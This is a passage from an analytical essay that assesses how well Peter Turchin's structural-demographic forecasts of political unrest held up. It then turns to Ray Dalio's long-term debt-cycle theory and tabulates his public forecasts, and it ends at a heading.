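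Even with a better value of *μ*₀, the equation would set no upper or lower limit on the elite's share of the population. It can also make that share drift upward when the relative wage averages 1. If the relative wage alternates between 0.8 and 1.2, for example, the share grows by 0.25*μ*₀ in each low year and shrinks by only 0.17*μ*₀ in each high one. Stachowiak and Pasek propose an extra term that slows the change as the share approaches 0% or 100%.

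Although the estimated size of the elite is impossible, the index for Poland since 1950 peaked when communism fell. Over the whole period, mass mobilization potential hardly changed, debt rose tenfold and elite mobilization potential rose almost 200-fold. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that *e* may actually measure resentment that builds up over years of low pay. That is plausible for a country where workers had little chance of joining any elite, but elite overproduction would then no longer be part of the explanation.

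Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, notes that the elite figures in the American version start from an arbitrary constant and are almost perfectly correlated with the relative wage. When she substitutes census data on elites, the index stays flat. The model's elite terms therefore express a theory about the consequences of low wages and provide no independent evidence that the elite has grown.

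### From an index to a forecast

Only changes in the index over time are meaningful, not its level, so Turchin drops constants such as *s*. Because the factors are multiplied, a 10% increase in any of them raises the index by 10%, and the factors with the largest proportional swings affect it most. Multiplication also gives a country with no government debt an index of zero, however poor its people and however divided its elite. Turchin avoided this in his Civil War model by holding the state component constant, arguing that the United States had no fiscal crisis at the time. Debt is also only a rough measure of fiscal distress. If debt doubles while interest rates halve, interest payments stay the same but the index doubles.

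No value of the index marks the point at which a country becomes dangerous. *Linking "Micro" to "Macro" Models of State Breakdown* (Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone, 2017) leaves open whether there is a threshold beyond which a shock becomes much more likely to set off violence. The index is also not a probability, so a thirteenfold increase does not make unrest thirteen times as likely. Researchers would need cases without unrest to convert the index into a probability, and the historical studies mostly lack them. Without that conversion, forecasts from the index cannot be given a Brier score.

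The index does not supply a date either. A forecaster has to project wages, debt, trust and the number of young adults, so the index for 2020 is only as good as those projections. For real wages, Turchin built a separate model with three influences: GDP per person, the balance between labor demand and supply, and non-market forces such as social norms and union power, which he represented by the real minimum wage. In American data from 1927 to 2012, GDP per person alone accounted for 73% of the variation in wages. Adding the labor balance raised this to 93%, and adding the minimum wage raised it to 98%.

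Turchin then assumed that wages respond after five years, a delay he chose because it matched the date when wage growth stopped in the late 1970s. He was more impressed that the model also followed the smaller ups and downs after that date. But he had fitted the model to those same years, so the match is weak evidence about later ones. The minimum wage is also a political decision, and Turchin acknowledged that a large increase could change the outlook. He expected demand for labor to stay flat until 2020, partly because of a forecast based on Kondratiev waves, so the projection depended to a small extent on a fixed-cycle theory.

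In his newsletter, Turchin recommends using several measures for each class of variable and making "multipath" forecasts, which allow for imperfect knowledge and unpredictable human decisions. Both would be improvements. A range of paths would at least show how much of a predicted rise depends on the assumed size of the elite.

### Pressures and triggers

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly along a fault until a sudden slip releases it. In structural-demographic theory, the pressures are the slow changes in wages, elite numbers and state finances that the index tracks. The trigger is the event that sets off the unrest, such as a death caused by police or a jump in food prices. Turchin and Korotayev think triggers may be impossible to predict, although they argue that the pressures cause many of them.

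The same kind of event can have different effects. Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian fruit vendor, set himself on fire in 2010 and started the Arab Spring. Opponents of the Vietnam War set themselves on fire in the United States in 1965, but no comparable revolt followed. Turchin and colleagues attribute the difference to the low pressures in America at the time.

In a model by Timur Kuran, people hide their opposition to a government until enough others show theirs. Small differences can then have large effects. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will protest alone, a second will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first person protests, although average discontent has hardly changed.

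About half a dozen people in Egypt set themselves on fire before the 2011 revolution without setting off a general uprising. On January 20, five days before the revolution began, *Time* published an article on why Egypt was not ready for one. Turchin and colleagues write that the effects of triggers "depend entirely" on structural factors and "facilitating circumstances". But wages and elite numbers can't have changed much in those few days, so facilitating circumstances must explain most of the difference. The distinction between pressures and triggers is sensible, but if the index is high and nothing happens, a forecaster can always reply that the trigger has not come yet.

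### Foreign influences and the 50-year cycle

The index covers only domestic pressures. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that a hostile neighbor, a rise in world food prices or a revolution in a similar country can also destabilize a state. The omission is serious for Poland, because the weakening of the Soviet Union contributed so much to the end of communist rule. Emigration can matter too. The number of Poles in their twenties peaked again around 2006, but Poland had joined the European Union in 2004 and many of them left to work abroad.

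Turchin also believes in a shorter cycle of violence, lasting about 50 years, which he calls the "fathers-and-sons" cycle. In the United States it peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. He and Korotayev give three reasons for leaving it out of the model. First, a simpler model concentrates on the forces that operate in every state, while the 50-year cycle is missing from Chinese data and favorable conditions can suppress it, as they think happened in America around 1820. Second, the original forecast did not include the cycle, and adding it afterwards would have contaminated the test. Third, its next peak was due around 2020, so including it would have reinforced the forecast anyway.

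The second reason is good, but the third creates a problem. If both theories predict unrest around 2020, unrest in 2020 cannot show which is right. One of them can make that prediction by counting 50 years from the last peak, the method Turchin rejects for long cycles. The riots and bombings of the late 1960s and early 1970s also came when, by his account, popular well-being was high and competition within the elite was low. He and his colleagues argue that these conditions kept the violence mild and brief, but a forecaster relying on the index alone would have had little warning of it.

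## The 2010 forecast of unrest in the United States and Western Europe

The most cited forecast in cliodynamics is a one-page letter that Turchin published in *Nature* in February 2010. He warned that political unrest was "likely" to increase over the following ten years in the United States and Western Europe. Turchin (2020) recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that people at his talks on past societies kept asking where their own stood in the cycle, so around 2006 he began to collect American data. By the time *Nature* asked a number of scientists for their forecasts, he had a working model, and its results for the United States scared him.

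### The claims in the letter

The letter gave several reasons for its forecast, and some advice:

- American wages had stagnated, the wealth gap had widened, there were more highly educated people than elite positions, and government deficits had ballooned. According to Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025), Turchin argued that these trends had intensified since the 1970s and were connected.
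- Political violence had spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another spike could come around 2020.
- A youth bulge was on its way, meaning a large generation of people in their twenties.
- Higher education should not grow "beyond the ability of the economy to absorb university graduates", in a passage that Georgescu quotes.

The predicted youth bulge did not occur, at least as a share of the population. Georgescu notes that the proportion of Americans aged 20 to 29 has stagnated for two decades.

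Turchin published the details of his model only in 2013, so readers in 2010 had little besides the letter to judge it by. Some read the letter as mainly about a fixed cycle. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* said Turchin argued that America and Europe were in a "predictable, 50-year cycle".

Turchin and Korotayev describe the forecast very differently in their 2020 assessment. They attribute it to the rising PSI and warn forecasters against counting the years since the last outbreak. They leave the 50-year cycle out of the assessment partly because, they say, the 2010 forecast had not used it. But the letter did cite the cycle, and nothing else in it pointed to a date as exact as 2020.

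Turchin may still have relied mainly on his model. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the index in the 2020 assessment uses data up to 2011 and projects from 2012, so it is not quite the version he had when he wrote the letter. In *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, Turchin (2012) was more modest about the date, calling a peak around 2020 "a simple projection, rather than a scientific prediction", since a scientific prediction requires understanding what causes the outbreaks.

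### Evidence for the 50-year cycle

The American evidence for the cycle comes from a database that Turchin describes in the 2012 article. It contains 1,590 riots, lynchings, assassinations, terrorist attacks and shooting rampages between 1780 and 2010, each with at least one death. A statistical search for regular rhythms found one of about 50 years and another of about 150 years, but the data contain only one complete example of the longer one, from roughly 1800 to 1950.

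The spikes themselves are probably real. Turchin compared 538 riots from a historian's collection with 307 that he found by searching the *Hartford Courant* newspaper, and the two counts rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.82. Only 115 riots appeared in both sources. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives about 1,436 riots in all (538 × 307 / 115). The two sources together contain 730, about half. But newspapers reported riots more fully as time went on, and Turchin warns against using the database to compare distant periods.

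He attributes the cycle to changes in the public mood. Once political killing begins, each side takes revenge and the violence escalates. Eventually most people long for peace, and the most violent leaders have died or lost their followers. Those who lived through the fighting then keep the country calm for 20 to 30 years. Their successors have no memory of the fighting, and if the underlying causes remain, it breaks out again. A full cycle therefore takes about two generations, or 40 to 60 years.

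The mechanism is plausible, but three spikes provide only two gaps to measure. If three events happen at random times, there is a 10% chance that both gaps will be within 10% of their average. Including the American Revolution would extend the series back to the 1770s, but the series would then be missing a spike around 1820. Favorable conditions supposedly suppressed that spike, yet favorable conditions did not prevent the one around 1970. A burst of violence in the 1830s also doesn't clearly fit the pattern.

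Turchin also finds waves of about 50 years in ancient Rome and in medieval and early modern Europe, but not in China. Before 2020, the economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that all this was enough "to mildly raise" his expectation of trouble around 2020, which seems about right. He also read the longer wave as pointing to an American peak in the decades around 2040, so the two waves together could fit unrest at almost any time in the first half of the century.

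### The assessment in 2020

Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast with the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which has yearly counts of domestic conflict for more than 200 countries. They used its counts of anti-government demonstrations, defined as peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people, and riots, defined as violent demonstrations or clashes of more than 100. They finished their analysis in January 2020, with data up to 2018.

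In the United States, the counts of riots and demonstrations both spiked in the late 1960s, then fell and stayed low until 2010, after which they rose about tenfold. Riots had outnumbered demonstrations in the 1960s, but after 2010 there were about five demonstrations for every riot. Britain's previous peak came in the early 1980s, with about two riots per demonstration. Both counts fell to very low levels before 2010 and then rose sharply, with demonstrations far outnumbering riots. France, Italy and Spain had similar increases. Turchin and Korotayev left out Germany because reunification complicates its figures.

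Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast was accurate. By the time *PLOS ONE* published their article in August 2020, the United States had been through the first months of the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In a postscript, they wrote that nobody could have predicted the virus from the theory, but that epidemics are more common in periods of crisis. They also expected the turbulence to continue, because such periods have typically lasted 10 to 15 years.

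### Scoring the rise in protest

The forecast deserves credit because Turchin published it in advance, it concerned places that most people considered stable, and unrest did increase. Turchin and Korotayev contrast it with Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argued that violence was declining in both the long and short term.

How much skill the forecast required depends on the baseline. If the 2000s were the calmest of the six decades since 1950, and each decade's unrest were independent of the last, the 2010s would have had a six in seven chance (86%) of being less calm, because an unusually quiet decade is hard to repeat. If unrest instead drifts up and down at random from its latest level, the chance is 50%. The letter used only the word "likely". If that is read as 75%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.06 (lower is better), far better than the 0.25 for a forecast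 of 50% but worse than the 0.02 for a forecast of 86%.

The size of the rise, which was tenfold, is more impressive than its direction, but the letter contained no prediction of size. Where the starting numbers are very low, a modest number of additional events can increase them tenfold.

The choice of outcome also favored the forecast. In 2012 Turchin had counted only events in which someone died, partly to exclude peaceful demonstrations, which he considered a normal part of democracy and "not instances of political instability". The 2020 assessment uses two measures, demonstrations and riots, and demonstrations are the larger. Riots also rose, so the result does not depend entirely on including demonstrations. But Goldstone designed the theory to explain revolutions and civil wars. The archive also counts revolutions, purges and major government crises, which Turchin and Korotayev set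 aside as too rare in mature democracies to analyze. The letter had not defined instability, so a decade with many marches and no revolution could still count as a success for the forecast.

Turchin and Korotayev stress that the forecast did not extrapolate a trend, because riots and demonstrations had been falling for decades. Whether the forecast went against the trend also depends on the measure. The 2012 article reports that lethal political violence had generally risen since the 1950s, driven in the last three decades mainly by terrorism and shooting rampages. Extending that trend in 2010 would have produced the same forecast.

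The counts come largely from news reports, including those of the *New York Times*. If editors became more interested in protest, or if digital archives made protests easier to find, the numbers would rise even if protests were no more common. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the archive has biases, and they checked its data on American riots against Turchin's own database. The two sources agreed on the broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, so it cannot confirm the rise that began just afterward. At least part of that rise was surely real, since the decade included Occupy Wall Street, the Women's March and Black Lives Matter, but its exact size is much less certain.

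The timing across countries is harder to reconcile with the theory. Pressures should build at different speeds depending on each country's wages, elites and finances, and the earlier peaks did come at different times. After 2010, unrest rose in all five countries together, which suggests a shared cause. Obvious candidates are the 2008 financial crisis and the spending cuts that followed, the example of the Arab Spring, and smartphones and social media, which made protests easier to organize. Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and Britain, and the British one dates from 2017, so no published model supported the Western European half of the forecast in 2010.

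They grant that modern countries are too closely connected to be independent cases, so unrest rising in five countries together is closer to one success than to five. They say retrodiction must therefore remain the main test of the theory, and a few forecasts can only add to confidence in it. In *A Chronicle of Revolution*, Turchin also distinguishes a prediction from a prophecy, saying that he made the forecast to test a theory and was not at all certain it would come true. That is reasonable, but the test was weak because unrest could have risen for many reasons unrelated to elite overproduction.

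### Wages, automation and elite incomes

Georgescu, an economist at the European Central Bank, examined whether the theory identified the right causes. In Turchin's account, American wages grew more slowly than the economy largely because there were too many workers for the available jobs. Georgescu cites a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that compared wages from 1980 to 2016 across 500 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as education, age and gender. Automation accounted for 63% of the variation and labor supply for about 11%.

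These percentages are not quite conclusive, because a comparison between groups would hardly show the effect of a labor surplus that held down everyone's pay. But the same study attributes about half of the fall in labor's share of the economy to automation, and that figure covers the whole country. Georgescu also cites competition from China, which eliminated 2 to 2.5 million manufacturing jobs in the United States.

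The cause of low wages doesn't affect the index, but it matters a great deal for policy. If the problem is too many workers with degrees, a government might limit university places. If machines are replacing people in routine work, as Georgescu believes, more education would help, and she criticizes the advice in the 2010 letter on these grounds. Turchin may have softened his view since. An archive page on his website, *Work on Political Instability*, summarizes an October 2026 article in *Le Monde* in which he opposes restricting access to university.

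Georgescu's second finding is that elite incomes in the model peak in the late 1980s and then fall steeply, while in census data the share of income going to the richest fifth of households rises steadily. The mismatch is serious, but the comparison is imperfect. The richest fifth is always a fifth of households, so its income cannot reflect the crowding that the theory describes. She measured elite numbers using a different group, households with incomes above $150,000 a year.

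Her figures for lawyers are stronger evidence, because Turchin treats law graduates as a sign of elite overproduction. Law school enrollment relative to population was level until 2009 and then fell. Graduates' incomes dropped to 75% of their pre-crisis level by 2011 but reached 154% of it by 2019. If law graduates are representative of would-be elites, the surplus was shrinking while the protests grew.

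She also tested how well relative wages, public debt, the youth share and distrust of government account for the number of American demonstrations between 1946 and 2018. Together they explained about 18% of the variation, so a forecaster could have learned little from them about any particular year. This does not refute the theory, which concerns slow pressures and need not explain why one year has more marches than the next. She thinks the model can help in understanding unrest but is of limited use for forecasting it.

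### Who belongs to the elite

Critics also dispute Turchin's use of the word "elite". In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, published in Persuasion, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that Turchin sometimes uses it to mean people with high incomes or a college degree, and sometimes the few who hold prestigious positions such as elected office. Mounk quotes Francis Fukuyama, who reviewed Turchin's book *End Times* (2023) and found that the category could include the top 1% of earners, the top 10% or "any college-educated professional". Fukuyama argued that such a flexible definition allows Turchin to detect elite overproduction in many periods.

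Mounk thinks the theory fails under either meaning. College graduates are doing well. The median household income is $117,600 for Americans with a bachelor's degree, compared with $80,610 for all households. About 5% of recent graduates are unemployed, and they are no more likely to be in jobs below their qualifications than recent graduates were three decades ago. Prestigious positions have always been scarce. New history PhDs outnumbered academic openings about as badly in the 1970s as they do now. He adds that most of Donald Trump's new supporters are working-class voters and few are frustrated academics.

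The last point is weaker than it looks because, in structural-demographic theory, a counter-elite gains power by mobilizing the discontented poor. Turchin would therefore expect working-class support for a billionaire outsider. Good average incomes also do not rule out a large and angry minority of graduates.

Turchin's work contains at least a partial answer to the charge of switching definitions. Elites compete for both wealth and office, and the PSI has a separate term for each. He expects the fiercest competition for government posts, because their number hardly grows. As evidence that the elite has grown, he cites data from the economist Edward Wolff showing that the number of households worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, rose tenfold over four decades. In *A book review essay*, Goldstone defends the theory by blaming superficial dismissals on the "regrettable oversimplification"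 of *End Times* that came with reaching a broad audience.

Researchers can reasonably define the elite differently for Qing China and modern America, but they have to choose each definition before they count, because it largely determines the result. If the American elite means households worth at least $10 million, it has grown tenfold by Wolff's figures, but if it means law students, it has not grown.

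### The 2017 forecast and the record since

In January 2017, after several people had challenged him to put numbers on his first forecast, Turchin made a much better one in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He expected the violence to be worse than around 1970 and perhaps as bad as around 1920. Using the database from his 2012 article, he predicted more than 100 lethal events in five years and more than five deaths per million people. He wrote that the theory was wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025.

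Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, reports that the latest five-year period "just exceeded" 100 events and counts the forecast as fulfilled. He doesn't mention the threshold for deaths, and the number of deaths almost certainly fell far short of it. The threshold was five deaths per million people, or about 1,700 deaths in a population of some 340 million. About 100 events would have to average 17 deaths each to reach that total, but nearly half of the events in the original database killed only one person.

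The forecast therefore failed by the rule Turchin set in 2017. The rule was arguably too strict, since he had pointed out that a single massacre can distort the number of deaths and that modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of gunshot wounds. But these were reasons to leave deaths out of the forecast beforehand. A fair assessment is that the forecast narrowly passed one threshold and missed the other.

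The threshold that Turchin did pass was also easier to pass than it appears. The database includes mass shootings at schools and workplaces, which he regards as a form of terrorism against institutions. In a comment on the 2017 post, a reader, Mike Alexander, compared the database with a magazine's list of mass shootings and estimated that the country already had about 70 such events every five years. If he was right, a rise of less than 50% was enough to pass the threshold.

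Turchin argued in 2012 that the decision to include such shootings hardly matters for detecting a trend, because a consistent definition affects every period alike. But here the count barely crosses a fixed threshold, so the decision could change the result. The comparison with 1920 and 1970 also goes against his own warning about comparing distant periods.

Turchin had expected a different kind of violence. Earlier spikes combined riots, lynchings, strikes and assassinations. In 2012 he wrote that other kinds of political violence might join the wave of shooting rampages, or that the wave might fizzle out. In 2026 he found that individuals acting on their own were responsible for most of the current violence, and called this an interesting new observation. This is also a problem for his theory, in which organized factions of the elite lead discontented crowds.

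Data from outside Turchin's group also show rising violence, but at low levels. Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) describes more threats against officials and a surge in extremist attacks, and notes the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September. Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades* cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which attributed three deaths in 2025 to far-right attacks and one to a far-left attack. Turchin's definition is much broader, but the contrast with 1919 is still large. By his count, at least 26 major race riots killed more than 1,000 people that summer. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* (2026) also puts today's violence far below that of America's worst eras, but finds that the trends resemble the beginnings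 of those eras.

Peaceful protest, by contrast, has reached record levels. Millions joined the "No Kings" marches against President Trump on June 14, 2025, probably the largest single day of protest in American history, according to The New Republic (2025). A gunman attacked Democratic legislators in Minnesota the same weekend. So the pattern of the 2010s has continued, with very large, mostly peaceful crowds and a small but growing number of deadly attacks.

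Turchin has moved from forecasting instability to declaring a revolution. In *End Times* he described a "revolutionary situation" that the governing elites could still defuse, but by 2025 he believed they had failed. In March 2026 he published what he called an interim assessment of "our revolution". These judgments are hard to score because neither the 2010 letter nor the 2017 forecast defined a revolution. Trump gained power through elections, and people who agree on every fact about his presidency could still disagree about whether it is a revolution.

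There is less later evidence for Western Europe. In a December 2018 post, "The 50-year Cycle of Political Violence Strikes Again", written after riots in Paris, Turchin noted that the last comparable outbreak in France had been in May 1968, almost exactly 50 years earlier. Less than two years later, he and Korotayev warned against counting years. When violence returned to Paris in October 2026, the magazine *Le Point* used his theory to explain it. Rioting in 2018 and again in 2026 is consistent with a long period of high pressure but fits a 50-year cycle less well. Neither theory specified these dates in advance.

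### Chile and multipath forecasts

The theory needs more tests of this kind. In their November 2026 review, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works mainly about structural-demographic theory, and only two of them set out to test it. In one, Turchin and Korotayev assessed their own model and confirmed it. In the other, Georgescu rejected the theory for industrial societies. Another 16 works applied the theory to particular cases, usually without specifying what a poor fit would look like. Applications clearly outnumber tests, although the review used a strict definition of a test. It classed the Qing study as an application even though that study compared the index with internal war decade by decade.

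Chile is a useful case because it lies outside the regions in the original forecast. A mass uprising there in October 2019 surprised Chilean elites and foreign observers, who had often praised Chile as a model of development. Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues, in *A study of the dynamics of Chilean political instability* (2024), attribute the uprising to elite overproduction and stagnant relative incomes. They report that the theory "was able to predict" the country's three most serious periods of tension in recent history, starting with the crisis of the late 1960s.

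However, they published five years after the uprising and already knew all three dates, so these are retrodictions. Ascui Gac's *Hypotheses Testing for the Structural-Demographic Model for Political Instability and Social Unrest* also presents a mathematical model of Chilean unrest. It cites Turchin and Korotayev's 2020 assessment, so it too came after the uprising. According to his website, Turchin posted his own analysis of Chile in November 2026. Using a model of Chile to forecast the next decade would be a real test of it.

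In February 2026 Turchin wrote that his team was adapting structural-demographic theory to twelve present-day countries and would publish predictions for each. Twelve forecasts would be far more informative than one, especially if some were for calm, because a theory that predicted unrest everywhere would score well during a worldwide wave of unrest without distinguishing one country from another.

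Turchin (2025), in *The Structural-Demographic State of America*, recommends making such forecasts with the multipath method, which he and several colleagues proposed in 2018. The forecaster runs a model forward many times with different inputs and government decisions to produce a range of possible futures. The method could also supply the probabilities that the 2010 and 2017 forecasts lacked. For example, if 700 of 1,000 runs had more than 100 lethal events, the forecast would be a 70% chance of exceeding 100, and anyone could later calculate its Brier score.

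A forecast that gives a range of paths can also be impossible to refute, if the range includes every outcome and carries no probabilities. To make it testable, the forecaster would have to publish the probability of each path in advance, with separate figures for a country that reforms and one that does not. Turchin would then no longer need the exception he attached to his 2017 forecast, that it would not apply if he testified before Congress.

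## Long-term debt cycles and Ray Dalio's forecasts

Government debt, one component of Turchin's index, is central to the theory of Ray Dalio, who founded Bridgewater Associates in 1975 and built it into the world's largest hedge fund. Dalio turned to history after the stock market surprised him in August 1971. He was a clerk on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange when President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. He expected stocks to fall, but they soared. He later learned that they had also risen after President Roosevelt did the same in 1933. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ray Dalio on Investing, Management, and the Changing World Order* (2021), he tells the economist Tyler Cowen that many events that surprised him had happened before, but not in his lifetime.

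### How debts build up

Dalio (2025), in *How Countries Go Broke*, starts with the short-term debt cycle, commonly called the business cycle. Borrowers can spend more than they earn for a while, but later they have to spend less. One person's spending is another's income, so a whole economy can boom on credit and slow down when the debts come due. When the economy is weak, the central bank cuts interest rates and people borrow more. When inflation gets too high, the bank raises rates and people borrow less. Dalio estimates that this cycle lasts about six years, give or take three.

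Each short cycle usually ends with more debt than the last, because people like to spend borrowed money and governments fight slumps by encouraging more borrowing. Over several decades, interest and repayments take a growing share of income, leaving less for other spending. Private borrowers typically get into trouble first. The government then borrows to rescue them, and eventually the central bank has to rescue the government.

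The arithmetic of government debt is simple. If *d* is debt as a share of GDP, then each year

change in *d* ≈ (*i* − *g*) × *d* + *p*

where *i* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of GDP (including inflation) and *p* is the deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP. By the figures in Dalio's book, American federal debt is about 100% of GDP, the projected interest rate is 3.5%, growth is 3.9% and the deficit before interest is about 2% of GDP. Debt then grows by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which accounts for most of the projected rise to 118% of GDP in 2035. At an interest rate of 4.5%, roughly the rate on new borrowing when Dalio was writing, it would grow by 2.6 points a year.

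Dalio's "death spiral" begins when investors notice this and sell the government's bonds. Interest rates rise, so the government has to borrow more to pay the interest, and more investors sell. A central bank can hold rates down for a time, but it has little room to cut them once they are near zero. It then creates money to buy the bonds itself, which Dalio calls monetizing the debt. He thinks the United States relied mainly on interest rates from 1971 to 2008 and on bond purchases from 2008 to 2020, and has since combined large deficits with central bank financing. A government that borrows in its own currency never has to default, but its lenders may get back money that buys much less.

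Governments can reduce their debts by spending less, raising taxes, renegotiating what they owe or creating money. Spending cuts and defaults shrink the economy, while new money causes inflation. Dalio recommends balancing the two effects, which he calls a "beautiful deleveraging". In his 35 historical cases, government debt fell on average from 89% to 70% of GDP after the currency lost value. Interest added 76 percentage points to the debt. Inflation reduced it by 38, economic growth by 26, budget surpluses before interest by 16, defaults and restructuring by 8, and central bank purchases by 7.

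Most of this mechanism is fairly ordinary economics. Irving Fisher described similar booms and busts in the 1930s, as did Hyman Minsky later in the century, although Dalio writes that nobody acknowledges the long-term debt cycle. Dalio's more unusual claim is that the cycle lasts about 80 years, give or take 25. He attributes this length to the human lifespan, since after about one lifetime few people remember the last big crisis and know to be careful.

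Dalio's range for the length of the cycle is too wide to be of much use. He dates the present cycle from 1945, so it could end at any time between 2000 and 2050. *I've studied 500 years of history* (Dalio 2026) gives the length as about 75 years, give or take 30, which moves the earliest end date back to 1990. He could have counted the 2008 crisis, 63 years after 1945, as the end of the cycle, but he treats it as a stage along the way. His 2025 book also gives a much more precise estimate, that the cycle is 90 to 95% complete. If 80 years is 90 to 95% of the total, the cycle will end between about 2029 and 2034. Nothing in the mechanism justifies that precision. The credit cycles Schüler measured averaged around 15 years, which matches neither of Dalio's two lengths.

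### From debt to civil war

Dalio's "Big Cycle" combines the debt cycle with cycles of conflict within and between countries, along with natural disasters and new technology. Fortune (2022) describes its six stages. A new government takes power, and peace and prosperity follow. Overspending and the concentration of wealth then weaken the system until it reaches Stage 5, a time of bad finances and intense conflict. Stage 6 is civil war or revolution, after which a new government starts the cycle again.

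Debt leads to conflict because someone has to pay for it. A government short of money must raise taxes or cut spending, and when the gap between rich and poor is wide, each side tries to make the other pay. This is especially hard for democracies, which depend on compromise, and voters may turn to a leader who promises to take control. Meanwhile, a rising foreign power may challenge the indebted one. In *The Coming Great Conflict*, Dalio reports that he studied more than 50 civil wars and revolutions and found that the most reliable leading indicator was "bankrupt government finances combined with big wealth gaps".

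Dalio's pairing of bankruptcy and inequality is close to structural-demographic theory, which also combines a failing state with a struggling population, although he has no separate measure of surplus elites. It also shares that theory's problem of missing cases where little happened. A study of 50 civil wars can't show how often bankruptcy and inequality led to nothing worse than angry elections. Dalio's 35 debt cases have the same problem, because he chose them as examples of the cycle. He adds that only about 20% of the roughly 750 currencies and debt markets that have existed since 1700 survive, and that all the survivors have lost much of their value. But nearly every currency loses value over a century of ordinary inflation, so the survivors would have lost value with or without an 80-year cycle.

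Japan is an awkward case for the link between debt and conflict. Its government owes 215% of GDP, more than twice the American figure. The central bank bought much of the debt and the yen fell, so investors in Japanese bonds have lost 45% since 2013 compared with investors in dollar bonds. This fits Dalio's account of how debts shrink in value, but he notes that Japan had no really big internal or external conflict during this time. He told Cowen that Japan's position is different because the country is a net lender to the rest of the world and mostly owes the debt to its own people and central bank. That may well be right, but it means a forecaster can't infer a high risk of civil war from a high level of debt without knowing much more about the country.

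### Dalio's public forecasts

Dalio has been more willing than most cycle theorists to attach dates and probabilities to his forecasts. Several forecasts in the table come from a critical list in *Predicting a Financial Crisis*, a post on the finance blog A Wealth of Common Sense. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Ray Dalio* describes the 1992 article. The warnings of 2022 and 2023 come from Lodewick (2022), *‘You’re starting to see all the classic early signs’*, and Taylor (2023), *Ray Dalio says the U.S. is facing a big-cycle debt crisis*. The list leaves out the many forecasts that Bridgewater sent only to clients, and it probably favors dramatic ones.

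| Date | Event forecast | Window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Depression after a wave of debt defaults | Imminent | Miss: defaults came, but a long boom followed |
| October 1992 | The US is already in a depression and growth will halt | Next few years | Miss: the economy grew throughout the decade |
| About 2007 | Major debt crisis | About a year | Hit |
| March 2015 | Market slump like 1937 if the Federal Reserve raises rates too soon | June or September 2015 | Untested: no increase until December, and no such slump afterwards |
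| September 2018 | Downturn and "dollar crisis", milder than 2008 | About two years | Recession in February 2020, caused by the pandemic; no dollar crisis |
| 2021 | US civil war (30%) | Ten years | Open until 2031 |
| November 2021 | High inflation will not be temporary | None | Mostly a hit |
| September 2022 | Recession and further falls in stocks | None | Miss: no recession in 2022 or 2023 |
| June 2023 | "Big-cycle debt crisis" and a worse economy | None | No crisis so far |
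| 2024 | US civil war (35–40%, later over 50%) | None | None so far |
| March 2025 | Debt "heart attack" in the US | Three years, give or take one | Open until 2029 |
| March 2025 | Major restructuring or monetization of debt in the main reserve currencies, if governments do not act (65%, then 80%) | Five years, then ten | Open until 2030 and 2035 |
| January 2026 | The US may be moving into the civil war stage | None | No civil war so far |

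In the early 1980s Dalio correctly identified a debt problem but wrongly predicted that it would cause a depression. He told Ritholtz (2018) he had calculated that American banks had lent emerging countries about 250% of the banks' own capital. He made his prediction in newspapers, on television and before Congress, and when Mexico defaulted in August 1982, he thought events had proved him right. But the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, stocks rose, and he lost so much that he had to borrow $4,000 from his father, according to Fortune (2025). He often tells this story and calls the forecast one of his biggest mistakes. The episode is also a reason for caution about the theory, because a central bank can sometimes stop a debt crisis from becoming a depression.

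Dalio's greatest success was forecasting the 2008 crisis. Marketplace's *Ray Dalio discusses the anatomy of the debt cycle* (2018) credits him with predicting it a year ahead, and he told Cowen that Bridgewater did so by studying the Great Depression. Both accounts came ten or more years later and include no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score. Still, few prominent investors saw the crisis coming, and Bridgewater had acted on its forecast.

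By 2015 Dalio was comparing current conditions with 1937, when tighter monetary policy ended the recovery from the Depression. According to *Bridgewater's Dalio* (2015), debts reached their limit in 1929 and 2007, interest rates fell to zero in 1931 and 2008, money creation began in 1933 and 2009, and stocks then rallied until 1936 and 2014. In 1937 stocks went on to fall by about half, and unemployment rose from 14% to 19%. MarketPulse reports that Dalio feared a similar rout if the Federal Reserve raised rates in June or September. The Federal Reserve waited until December and raised them only slightly. It had raised them nine times by the end of 2018, and no slump like that of 1937 followed, so the parallel failed, although his warning about a rise in June or September was never tested.

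Dalio kept the comparison anyway. Bloomberg Opinion's *Ray Dalio Sees Parallels to 1930s in Today’s Markets* reports that he told Ritholtz the world looked most like the late 1930s, and his 2025 book compares the present with 1905–14 and 1933–38. But if 2015 corresponded to 1937, 2025 should correspond to 1947, when the war was over and a new cycle had begun. Because he was still comparing the present with the 1930s ten years later, the analogy can't be used to predict when events will happen.

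### The 2018 forecast and the pandemic

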